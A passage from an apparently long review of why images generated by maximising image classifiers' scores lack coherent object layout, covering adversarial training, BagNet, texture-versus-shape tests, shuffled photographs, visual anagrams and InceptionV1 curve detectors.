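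A better test would start with a coherent image made with a strong prior, remove the prior, and continue the search while recording the score. If the object stayed whole and scored higher than the fragments found by a search from noise, the classifier would be giving higher scores to coherent objects. If the object broke up or multiplied while the score rose, the prior had been keeping it whole. The ostrich experiment comes close, but it kept smoothing the image and reported no scores. Researchers could also keep the prior and substitute a classifier that cannot distinguish whole objects from rearranged ones, so that any remaining coherence would have to come from the prior.

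### From CLIP to ImageNet classifiers

The most convincing recent images come from CLIP, and an ImageNet classifier may well not produce images as good. Captions include numbers and relations, as in "a group of people sitting around a table", so training on them may reward some knowledge of how things are arranged that training on single labels does not. A search using CLIP can also add a score for how well the image matches the phrase "cohesive single subject", which an ImageNet classifier cannot provide.

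The design of the network seems to matter less. Both teams mainly used CLIP models built as vision transformers, but Fort and Whitaker report that other designs work similarly well, and D'Orazio and colleagues show images from a ResNet version. Neither team generated images from the class scores of an ImageNet classifier. Fort and Whitaker used their layers in an older style-transfer method without CLIP and saw fewer fine artefacts, but in style transfer a photograph already supplies the layout.

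The closest evidence comes from *VITAL*, which also tested a version of DeepInversion that works at more than one resolution. When it generated 64 images at a time from ResNet-50, the network gave only 50% of them the intended label, compared with 100% for the ordinary version, and the FID worsened from 36 to 176. When it generated images one at a time, the FID was almost the same for both versions, at 122 and 124. These results show that adding coarser resolutions to a search is not enough by itself to improve images from an ImageNet classifier. Fort and Whitaker's layers might still help, because DeepInversion differs from Direct Ascent Synthesis in many other ways.

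## Retraining the classifier to resist small changes

Another way to look for the cause is to keep the same simple search and change how the classifier learns. If the images get better, the improvement must come from the classifier. The best-studied change is adversarial training, which produces a robust classifier.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training first alters each photograph, within a small limit, to make the loss as high as possible. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

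`min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]`

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, x is a photograph with label y, δ is the change to its pixels, and S is the set of allowed changes. E is the average over the training photographs.

Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, each step changes a value by 0.01, and no value may end up more than 0.03 from its original. In a photograph of a beagle, the loss would increase if one pixel value rose from 0.50 or another fell from 0.20. The first step changes them to 0.51 and 0.19, and after three steps they reach the limit at 0.53 and 0.17. The program then updates the weights to make "beagle" more probable for this altered photograph.

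Suppose two patterns each add 1.5 to the "beagle" score. One is a faint texture that shifts 150,000 pixel values by 0.01, each with a weight of 0.001. The other is a dark nose that shifts 1,000 values by 0.5, each with a weight of 0.003. Changing every value by 0.03 can lower the texture's contribution by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 4.5, three times what it added, but the nose's contribution by only 0.09. During retraining, the network therefore learns to rely on the nose.

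### Images from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in this way. They limited the total change to each photograph (the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values) to 3, which is typically under 1% of the brightness range per pixel value. They then generated images by following a chosen label's gradient for 60 steps, without smoothing, random shifts or a second network. Each generated image could differ from its starting image by up to 40 on the same measure, about 13 times the training limit.

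Each starting image was a blur in colours typical of its label, rather than plain noise. To make it, the researchers calculated the average photograph for that label and how its pixel values vary together, then drew a random image with the same statistics. They did this at a quarter of the full resolution, which made the image blurry. Such a blur can suggest a layout, for example by colouring the top of the image like sky. But recognisable objects can appear without it, since the search that produced the hummingbird feeder also used a robust classifier and started from plain grey.

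The researchers showed randomly chosen results, which contained recognisable animals and objects. They calculated the Inception Score, which is high when another classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary. Their ImageNet images scored 259, while BigGAN, a generator trained to imitate photographs, scored 233 and the photographs themselves scored 332. Their images had a much worse FID than BigGAN's (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the high Inception Score partly reflects the method, because images optimised to get a confident label from one classifier often get one from another too.

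Neither score measures whether an animal has four legs or a face has two eyes. Both also depend on the network used to evaluate the images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) used an ordinary network and a robust one to evaluate the same faces, which had been reconstructed from a robust classifier. The robust network matched about twice as many faces to the intended person as the ordinary one did.

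Images generated from robust classifiers still have some defects. When Santurkar and colleagues blanked out a square of a photograph and used the search to fill it in, some of the results looked clearly wrong to a person. Another robust classifier, trained only to tell horses from zebras, seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so the search failed to turn zebras into horses.

The search caused part of the problem. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) applied a different search to the same robust classifier and raised its average confidence in the intended label from 0.71 to 0.79 over 1,000 images. The new images also had more detailed backgrounds, though more detail does not mean better arrangement. Better-looking images rarely also score higher on the same classifier, but here they did, as the *not reached* explanation predicts.

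### One object or scattered parts

Randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's score for an image with its average score over many noisy copies, can also produce such images without adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) trained a network on noisy photographs and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images resembled their labels but often lacked overall coherence. One for "solar dish", for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

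With a lot of noise, the search tended to produce a single object, while with little noise it scattered features around the image. This is some of the most direct evidence that the classifier, and not just the search, affects whether an image is coherent.

It is less clear that the network trained with more noise learned more about arrangement. Heavy noise hides small details, so a network trained with it has to rely on large shapes, and fewer large shapes fit into an image. Averaging over noisy copies also smooths the gradient, much as an image prior would. Kaur and colleagues changed both the network and the gradient whenever they changed the noise, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

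### Backgrounds

Robust classifiers can depend more on backgrounds than ordinary ones do. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained networks on photographs in which the object had been pasted onto the background of another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class. Accuracy was lower with the random-class backgrounds, by 9.7% in relative terms for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest limit on total change.

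The effect was weaker in networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. Five of those ten had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, compared with nine of the ten trained with a limit on total change.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference with a simple linear model. When the total change to an image is limited, an attacker can apply all of it to the object if the network uses only the object, but has to divide it between the object and the background if the network uses both. A separate limit on each pixel value doesn't force this division, because the attacker can change the background and still change the object just as much. Santurkar and colleagues limited the total change, so scenery in their images may come partly from the training.

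### Why the gradients look meaningful

The gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like noise, while that of a robust one often traces the object. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) treats robust training as a prior on what the network learns. On this view, a robust classifier already contains part of the prior that a search usually adds to the image.

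Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more precise account. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all images, which can be pictured as a thin sheet (a manifold). At any photograph, the gradient g splits into a part along the sheet, which leads to other plausible photographs, and a part pointing off it. A small change u alters the score by about g·u, so a change pointing off the sheet is affected only by the second part. The share of the network's sensitivity that lies off the sheet is therefore

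`share = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²`

If the gradient has a part of length 3 along the sheet and a part of length 4 off it, the off-sheet part makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. If training shrinks the off-sheet part from 4 to 1, its share falls to 1/10, or 10%. A network that barely responds to changes off the sheet must have a gradient that lies almost along it, and following that gradient changes the photograph in ways people recognise.

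Robust training penalises sensitivity both along the sheet and off it. The network needs sensitivity along the sheet to tell photographs apart, but it can lose the rest without losing accuracy. In experiments on CIFAR-10, strengthening robust training at first reduced sensitivity off the sheet and left sensitivity along it roughly unchanged. Beyond a certain point, both kinds of sensitivity fell, as did accuracy. The gradients most resembled a diffusion model's when robust training was of intermediate strength. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect.

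They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient is unaffected by anything unrelated to the label. When they added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, a robust network was relatively insensitive to noise on the letter. This can be consistent with the finding that robust networks rely more on backgrounds, because ImageNet backgrounds often carry information about the label, whereas the letter carried none about the digit.

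Other explanations do not rely on the sheet. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, argue from visual evidence that recognisable gradients require only that the score changes smoothly and that the boundary between labels faces the right way. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, give each image an energy, which is low if the network treats the image as likely. They find that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around real photographs. If so, the classifier has acquired something like p(x), the factor that ordinary classifiers lack. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) supports part of this account, finding that adversarial training narrows the energy gap between photographs and their adversarial versions.

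Two recent studies of face classifiers test the idea of the sheet. Each label is a person, and a generator trained on other faces supplies the set of plausible images. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the gradients of ordinary classifiers lie only slightly closer to this set than random directions do. They then trained classifiers to bring their gradients closer to the set, and the faces reconstructed from these classifiers were more recognisable. Because they changed the training, this is better evidence than a correlation.

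Smith and colleagues compared a wider range of networks and found that the gradients of adversarially trained ones traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. But the match between a network's gradients and the generator's faces only weakly predicted the success of the reconstructions, and the network's robustness was a much better predictor. The direction of the gradient seems to be only part of the explanation. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar limit when they measured the sets of images that classifiers accept. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in these sets matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

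These accounts mostly concern small changes to a photograph or to a face made by a generator. The parts of those images are already in the right places, so a sensible gradient there doesn't show that the classifier could arrange the parts itself.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

If robust classifiers had learned to see objects as people do, they should agree with people about unfamiliar images too. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the first confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and the second confidently gave another, such as "race car". The search minimised

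`−log p₁(lion|x) − log p₂(race car|x)`

which is close to zero only if both probabilities are close to 1. It looked only at images that BigGAN could draw, and it did not use the classifiers' gradients. In each round it tried 22 candidate images and moved towards the better ones. With eight labels, six pairs of classifiers and three images for every combination, this gave 1,008 images.

Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

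This test is severe because it is designed to find mistakes. Two classifiers may agree about nearly every photograph while relying on different things, so testing them on more photographs would reveal little. When they give an image opposite labels, anyone who chooses between those labels must disagree with at least one of them.

The design also forced the average agreement over all four classifiers to be about 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. An individual classifier could still have done far better. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The real result shows that none of the four stood out as a close match to people, but it doesn't mean that robust classifiers in general agree with people only by chance.

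A milder test better reflects the typical gap between classifiers and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers, not used to make the images, on the same images. On average, these classifiers matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were more robust did not match people noticeably better.

All of these classifiers were trained with a limit on each pixel value, so the results may not hold for networks like the one Santurkar and colleagues used. The study also didn't include ordinary classifiers, which might have done worse. In earlier work on simpler images, people tended to agree more with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. Choosing between "lion" and "race car" also doesn't test arrangement directly, because a jumble of lion parts still looks more like a lion than a race car.

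### Whether robust training teaches arrangement

Adversarial training gives a network little direct reason to learn how parts fit together. Suppose a dog's nose covers 20 by 20 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.5 in each colour. Moving it elsewhere changes 800 pixels in three colours, a total change of √(2,400 × 0.25), or about 24. That is eight times the limit of 3, so training never includes such an image. The labels also stay the same, and the layout that all dogs share still does little to help distinguish breeds. This fits the finding that adversarial training barely changes how sensitive classifiers are to rearranged parts.

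Training could still help indirectly. The outline of a whole animal is a large, high-contrast pattern that small pixel changes can't erase, so a robust network may rely on it more than an ordinary one does. It can also rely on separate eyes and patches of fur for the same reason.

The better images show that the static comes from faint patterns that raise an ordinary classifier's score. Once retraining removes that effect, a plain search produces images with visible parts. But a well-formed dog from a robust classifier is evidence only about that classifier. The ordinary one has different weights and may never have learned the same things.

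Different labels might teach a classifier more directly how parts should be arranged. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) trains a robust classifier to distinguish a generator's unfinished images from ones made by running the generator backwards from real photographs. A misplaced leg could help the classifier tell the two kinds apart. The classifier's gradient then corrects new images as the generator produces them.

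## Testing classifiers on rearranged objects

The most direct way to test whether a classifier depends on the arrangement of an object's parts is to move them and see whether its output changes. These tests don't require searching for a class's best image, so a failed search can't explain the result.

### Textures and small patches

Some of the first evidence came from texture synthesis, a 2015 method that uses a classifier's responses to turn a photograph into a texture. The method multiplies the responses of each pair of channels in a layer at every position, then adds up each pair's products over the whole image. It then changes a noise image until that image's totals match the photograph's. If an eye channel and a fur channel respond strongly at the same spot in the photograph, they must also do so somewhere in the new image, but the location can differ. The result has the photograph's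 details in a scrambled layout.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 on such images. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of them very hard to recognize. The test favors VGG-16 because the method used to make the images reproduces the internal responses of this kind of network. The method does not work with newer designs such as ResNet.

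Brendel and Bethge also built a classifier, BagNet, that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts at all. They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its three-wide filters with filters one value wide, which add nothing to the receptive field. The last units see patches only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. BagNet scores every patch separately for each label c and takes the average:

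`S(c) = average over all patches of s(c, patch)`

Rearranging the patches without altering them leaves this average unchanged. The researchers point out that five loose wheels would give such a classifier stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of one would.

BagNet still does well on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches, it ranks the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it does so for 87.6%. A classifier can therefore do most of the ImageNet task without using information about how an object's parts fit together.

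The researchers also looked for the patches that gave each label its highest scores. For "tench", these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the photograph. A 33-pixel patch covers about 15% of the image's width, which is too small to fit most whole hands, so BagNet cannot determine whether a hand has a thumb or five fingers. Replacing a patch of plain background with another finger also raises the average score, so the image with BagNet's highest "tench" score might well be full of fingers.

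Ordinary classifiers share this behaviour to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge covered patches of a photograph one at a time, then all together, and measured how far the class score dropped. If a network adds up independent evidence from each patch, the separate drops should sum to the joint drop, as they do for BagNet when the patches are far enough apart. They nearly did for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. The match was worse for deeper and more accurate networks, so BagNet is a poorer model of those.

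### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set texture and shape against each other. They used style transfer, a relative of texture synthesis, to give the shape of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each of 1,280 such "cue-conflict" images to one of 16 categories. The researchers ignored answers that matched neither object and calculated

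`shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)`

The share was 95.9% for people, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that ImageNet classifiers are strongly biased towards texture.

They used "texture" to mean any region whose statistics are the same throughout. A field of identical bottles counts as a texture under this definition, and so would a generated image full of lighthouses. The bias they measured may therefore include a preference for repeated objects as well as for fur or skin.

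Training on different images can change the result. The same researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes most local clues to the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on the repainted images had the correct label among its top five 79.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs. The figure for a BagNet with 9-pixel patches fell from 70.0% on ordinary photographs to 10.0% on repainted ones.

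Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the cue-conflict test does not isolate texture. The texture in these images also includes colours and pieces of contour. It fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence over the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conspicuous cue can determine how a network classifies a cue-conflict image, even if the network relies mainly on something else in ordinary photographs.

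Their point about the background has independent support. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) had already reported that the preference for shape increased in every model tested as the background texture faded.

### Shuffled photographs

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by weakening one kind of information at a time, then measured the remaining accuracy. They took 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They disturbed shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the squares. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

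Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. Participants then chose from an alphabetical list of category names, without icons, or clicked "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network assigned the right category a total probability above 0.5.

| Viewer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Fine texture smoothed | Greyscale |
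|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The paper describes these figures as shares of each viewer's accuracy on the original photographs, but elsewhere gives the same numbers as plain accuracies. For the standard ResNet-50, which classified 95% of the originals correctly, the two interpretations differ by about one percentage point or less in the 6-by-6 test.

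The squares in the 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling them can put a dog's head below its paws, yet the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, so it depends little on the layout of the whole object. The squares in the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, small enough to cut through a muzzle or a wheel, and accuracy dropped to 28%. A 37-pixel square of fur still looks like fur, so a network that relied only on texture should have lost much less accuracy. The network probably relies on local shape, meaning the contours of parts and how they join over short distances.

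The experiment is less reliable for judging whether shape or texture matters more to the networks. By the paper's measures, taken at a nearly identical setting, the smoothing left about half of the fine detail, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. The networks may have done better on the smoothed images partly because the smoothing removed a smaller share of the texture than the shuffle did of the shape.

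Shuffling also adds straight seams. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the seams from shuffled photographs onto intact ones. With a 4-by-4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 81% with seams alone and 55% with shuffling. With an 8-by-8 grid, it scored 54% with seams alone and 7% with shuffling. The seams cause much of the drop in accuracy, but the displaced pieces cause more. The strict rule for correct answers had a smaller effect. When the researchers took the highest-scoring category as the answer, accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%.

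Newer training raised the same architecture's score from 28% to 62%. This training includes methods that erase pieces of photographs or paste in pieces of others. These methods may teach the network to use more varied clues, but as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, they also make shuffled photographs more familiar to it.

### Why small patches and shuffled squares give different results

BagNet classifies photographs well from 33-pixel patches, but these patches overlap and come from all over the image. Shuffling an image in 37-pixel squares leaves few of them intact, so BagNet's success doesn't imply that a ResNet-50 should be able to classify the shuffled image. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel square in only 5 × 5 = 25 positions. If patches could start at any pixel, there would be 37 × 37 = 1,369 positions per square, so less than 2% of the patches would avoid a seam. For 75-pixel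 squares, the figure is 43² / 75², or about 33%.

The 6-by-6 shuffle would therefore disrupt nearly all the evidence that BagNet uses, even though BagNet does not represent whole objects. A large drop in accuracy on this test shows that a network needs intact details roughly the size of a square or larger, but not that it represents how those details form an animal.

The dispute over texture is also partly about definitions. A wheel repeated across an image is a texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, but Burgert and colleagues treat the outline of a wheel as local shape. A classifier that counts wheels regardless of how they connect would fit much of the evidence in both papers.

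### Silhouettes put back together wrongly

Silhouettes have no interior texture, so they test shape more directly. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022) disrupted the overall form of animal silhouettes while preserving their local features. Each silhouette was cut across the middle, and its lower half was flipped left to right and rejoined to the upper half. In this "Frankenstein" animal, a bear's head might face left while its legs face right, but nearly all of its outline is unchanged.

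The altered silhouettes confused people but not the networks. According to a statement from York University, where Elder works, changes meant to make the networks more like brains did not make them sensitive to the whole form. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* summarises earlier tests in which Baker and other colleagues scrambled the relations between an object's parts while keeping many of its local edges. They concluded that the networks used local contours but seemed to have no access to global shape.

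This agrees with the 3-by-3 shuffle, since one cut leaves most local contours whole. But flipping half of a nearly symmetrical animal hardly changes it, and black silhouettes don't show the eyes, nose or other internal parts. A network might be sensitive to the layout of a face without being sensitive to the reversal of a body.

### Two animals from the same 16 pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed a test using generated pairs of images. Both images in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so a classifier cannot identify the object from the pieces alone.

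A diffusion model made each pair of images. At every step, it estimated how to remove noise from the pieces in both orders, with a different animal as the goal for each. The program put the second estimate back into the first order and combined the two. Gradually, the same pieces came to form one animal in the first order and the other animal in the second. All the images had the same black-paint style and a grey background.

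The Configural Shape Score, called the arrangement score here, is the share of pairs for which a network identifies both animals. A network that only counts what is in the pieces gives both images the same label, so it can't get both right. Random guessing among the nine animals succeeds on 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2%.

The researchers tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs. The results varied widely, and the best networks came close to human performance.

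| Network | Main source of training | Arrangement score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches | Labels | 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 77.8% |

Rearranging the pieces creates new details where they meet, and a network might recognise an animal from those details alone. BagNet could use information from both sides of a join but scored near chance. Its best version got four pairs right, when guessing would average about one, so short-range details at the joins help little.

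The ViT-B/16 and SigLIP networks have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%, but their arrangement scores differ by 54 percentage points. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can recognise an object from its arrangement. The test used only 72 pairs, but the scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated it with 1,440, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99.

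Training on repainted photographs greatly increased the shape share but had little or no effect on the arrangement score. Adversarial training also increased the shape share without affecting the arrangement score. The researchers tested it with limits on total change of up to 5, a range that includes the limit of 3 used for the robust-classifier images described earlier. Letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their responses produced the same pattern.

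One reason is that the shape share can rise without any improvement in how a network handles shape. Doshi and colleagues deleted the texture from the backgrounds of cue-conflict images and tested ordinary networks again. Without retraining, the networks' shape shares rose about as much as training on repainted photographs had raised them. Researchers still use both kinds of test, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests the same networks on cue-conflict images and shuffled squares.

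### Where a network combines distant parts

Only the attention layers in a vision transformer pass information between patches, so researchers can find out where the network combines distant parts. DINOv2-B/14 divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and collects information for the final label in an extra entry called the class token.

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one stage of the network at a time. Each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps in one condition, and only from patches further away in the other. The class token could still receive information from every patch in both conditions, so the restriction affected only how patches exchanged information with each other.

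Restricting attention to nearby patches in the middle stages greatly changed the class token and lowered the arrangement score. The same restriction in the earliest or latest stages had much less effect. Restricting attention to distant patches changed almost nothing at any stage. The middle stages are apparently where each patch's meaning comes to depend on distant parts of the image. For example, the network might represent a dark curve as part of a trunk or a tail depending on what is elsewhere in the image.

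The first condition removes more information than the second. Away from the image's edges, a patch has 13 patches within two steps, including itself, so the first condition blocks 243 of 256 sources and the second blocks only 13. Some of the difference in their effects may therefore reflect how much information each removes. But the amount removed can't explain why the same restriction disrupted ViT-B/16, which has a low arrangement score, less than it disrupted DINOv2.

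A second experiment included networks without attention. The researchers compared each network's responses to three kinds of image pair: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming the same animal, and different pieces forming different animals. In the early layers of an EVA-CLIP model, which learned from captions, responses were most similar for pairs with the same pieces. By the last layers, responses to two wolves made from different pieces were more similar than responses to a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In ResNet-50, pairs with the same pieces produced more similar responses than pairs with the same animal, even in the last layers.

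This favours the *not learned* explanation for ResNet-50 over *not required*. If the network had represented which animal the pieces formed but the class score did not depend on it, some layer before the score should have separated the two animals clearly. However, the comparison covers all the responses in a layer at once, so it could miss a few units that encode arrangement.

### What teaches a network about arrangement

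Doshi and colleagues attribute high arrangement scores mainly to training that makes small views of an image agree with the whole. DINOv2 learns to predict from a small crop the output that another copy of the network gives for a larger crop. Training with captions may have a similar effect, because a crop that shows only a trunk must still match a sentence about an elephant. The networks also differ in their training images, so comparing SigLIP with ViT-B/16 does not isolate the effect of captions.

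A network can learn more about arrangement from labels than ViT-B/16's score of 23.6% suggests. ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position in the image. Most supervised versions that instead use rotary position embedding, which encodes how far apart two patches are, scored over 51%. If the training recipes were the same, the original network's architecture kept it from using information in its training data.

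Training a network to identify people can also make it sensitive to small differences in arrangement. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, edited photographs of 48 women. They changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and mouth, or replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. Changing the distances altered the responses of two face-recognition networks more than replacing the features did.

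Editing the distances also changed the pixels slightly more, but the networks amplified this difference. Strehle and colleagues suggest that spacing is useful for distinguishing similar faces. An ImageNet classifier doesn't have to distinguish them, because it has no label for human faces. Every edited face had a normal layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the face networks would reject a face with the mouth above the eyes.

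Generated scenes may be malformed because networks lose information about position as they process an image. In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) changed either the objects in a scene or their layout and measured how four convolutional networks responded. Early layers were more sensitive to the layout and later ones to which objects were present. A class score computed from the later layers might therefore be almost as high for a piece of boat in the sky as for one in the water.

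### Predictions for generated images

People kept 76% of their accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle, and they can also tell a wolf from an elephant made of the same pieces. They can do both because recognizing a shuffled object without its normal arrangement is a different skill from using arrangement to tell animals apart when the pieces don't help. CLIP's strong result on shuffled photographs is therefore not evidence that it ignores arrangement.

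The tests suggest that images generated from an ordinary ResNet-50 will have well-formed details but a poor overall layout. Based on the shuffling experiment, the details should hold together over distances between a sixth and a third of the image's width. The images of eyes without faces and scattered pieces of pepper roughly fit this description. Images from robust classifiers should have clearer parts that are no better arranged, and images from models such as SigLIP should have more coherent objects if they are generated with the same search.

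The convincing images made from CLIP fit the last prediction, but they were made with different search methods than most images from ImageNet classifiers. No published study appears to have measured both the arrangement score and the coherence of generated images in the same networks. A direct test would be to generate images from Doshi and colleagues' 86 networks with one search method and ask people to judge how coherent the images are.

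Even a perfect arrangement score would not guarantee that a generated image shows a single, well-formed animal. Each test image shows one animal, so the arrangement score does not measure whether adding a second would lower the class score. If it would not, that may explain why searches on CLIP still produce duplicated objects. The arrangement score also depends only on which label the network ranks first, so a network could identify every pair correctly and still give its highest class score to a jumble, as the pepper classifier with a bonus for a complete outline does.

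The shuffling results have a similar limitation. A dog's class score could fall from 20 to 12 after shuffling and still be the highest of all the labels, so accuracy would not change, but a search for high scores would strongly favour the intact dog. The 83% that ResNet-50 kept therefore shows that it can recognise badly arranged objects, but not that it scores them as highly as intact ones.

None of these experiments rearranged a human hand. The closest evidence is the fingers in BagNet's "tench" patches, which show only that one network can use fingers to classify an image without information from the whole hand.

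## What edge, curve and part detectors encode

The tests with rearranged objects suggest that ordinary classifiers depend much less on an object's overall layout than on how details join over short distances. The detectors inside InceptionV1 offer a partial explanation. In 2020, Olah and colleagues began a series of articles in the online journal Distill that trace how the network's weights combine simple detectors into more complex ones. Some of these clearly encode arrangement, but each encodes only a few spatial relations.

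### From edges to curves

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 channels in the first five layers into families. Many second-layer channels combine several first-layer edge detectors with similar orientations, including pairs that differ only in which side of the edge is dark. These channels respond to an edge almost regardless of its exact position or which side is darker, so they lose some information about position long before the network detects an eye or a finger.

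The third layer combines edges into lines, corners and tiny curves. The fourth combines small curves into circles, and some of its circle detectors act as eye detectors. The fifth detects larger curves and object boundaries, and has crude detectors for very small heads.

The best-studied units are ten curve detectors in the fifth layer. Each responds to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels at a different orientation. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each detector to a smaller curve detector in the previous layer. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, so the later unit responds when short curves lie end to end along a longer one. Smaller detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

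Suppose the arc crosses five cells of the grid, each with a weight of 1, and the smaller detector responds with 2 in each cell. The total is then 10, and moving one short curve off the arc lowers it to 8. The unit is sensitive to arrangement, but a gap only weakens its response.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested these units on drawings of curves that varied in orientation and curvature. The best drawings raised a unit's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet images. Angles also raised the response when one of their two lines ran along the preferred curve, and straight edges at the right orientation had a partial effect. Changes in colour made little difference, but barely visible changes to a drawn curve shifted the response by several standard deviations.

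For one unit, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 ImageNet images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit responded to them. The strongest responses came from clear curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned. But strong responses are rare, so clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only about 55% of the unit's total output across ImageNet. Some of the rest may also have come from curves, since many of the other images contained faint ones that he had missed when sorting.

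The researchers then set the weights of an artificial neural network by hand, based on what they had found. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-set curve units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence about the learned units than a picture of what activates them most.

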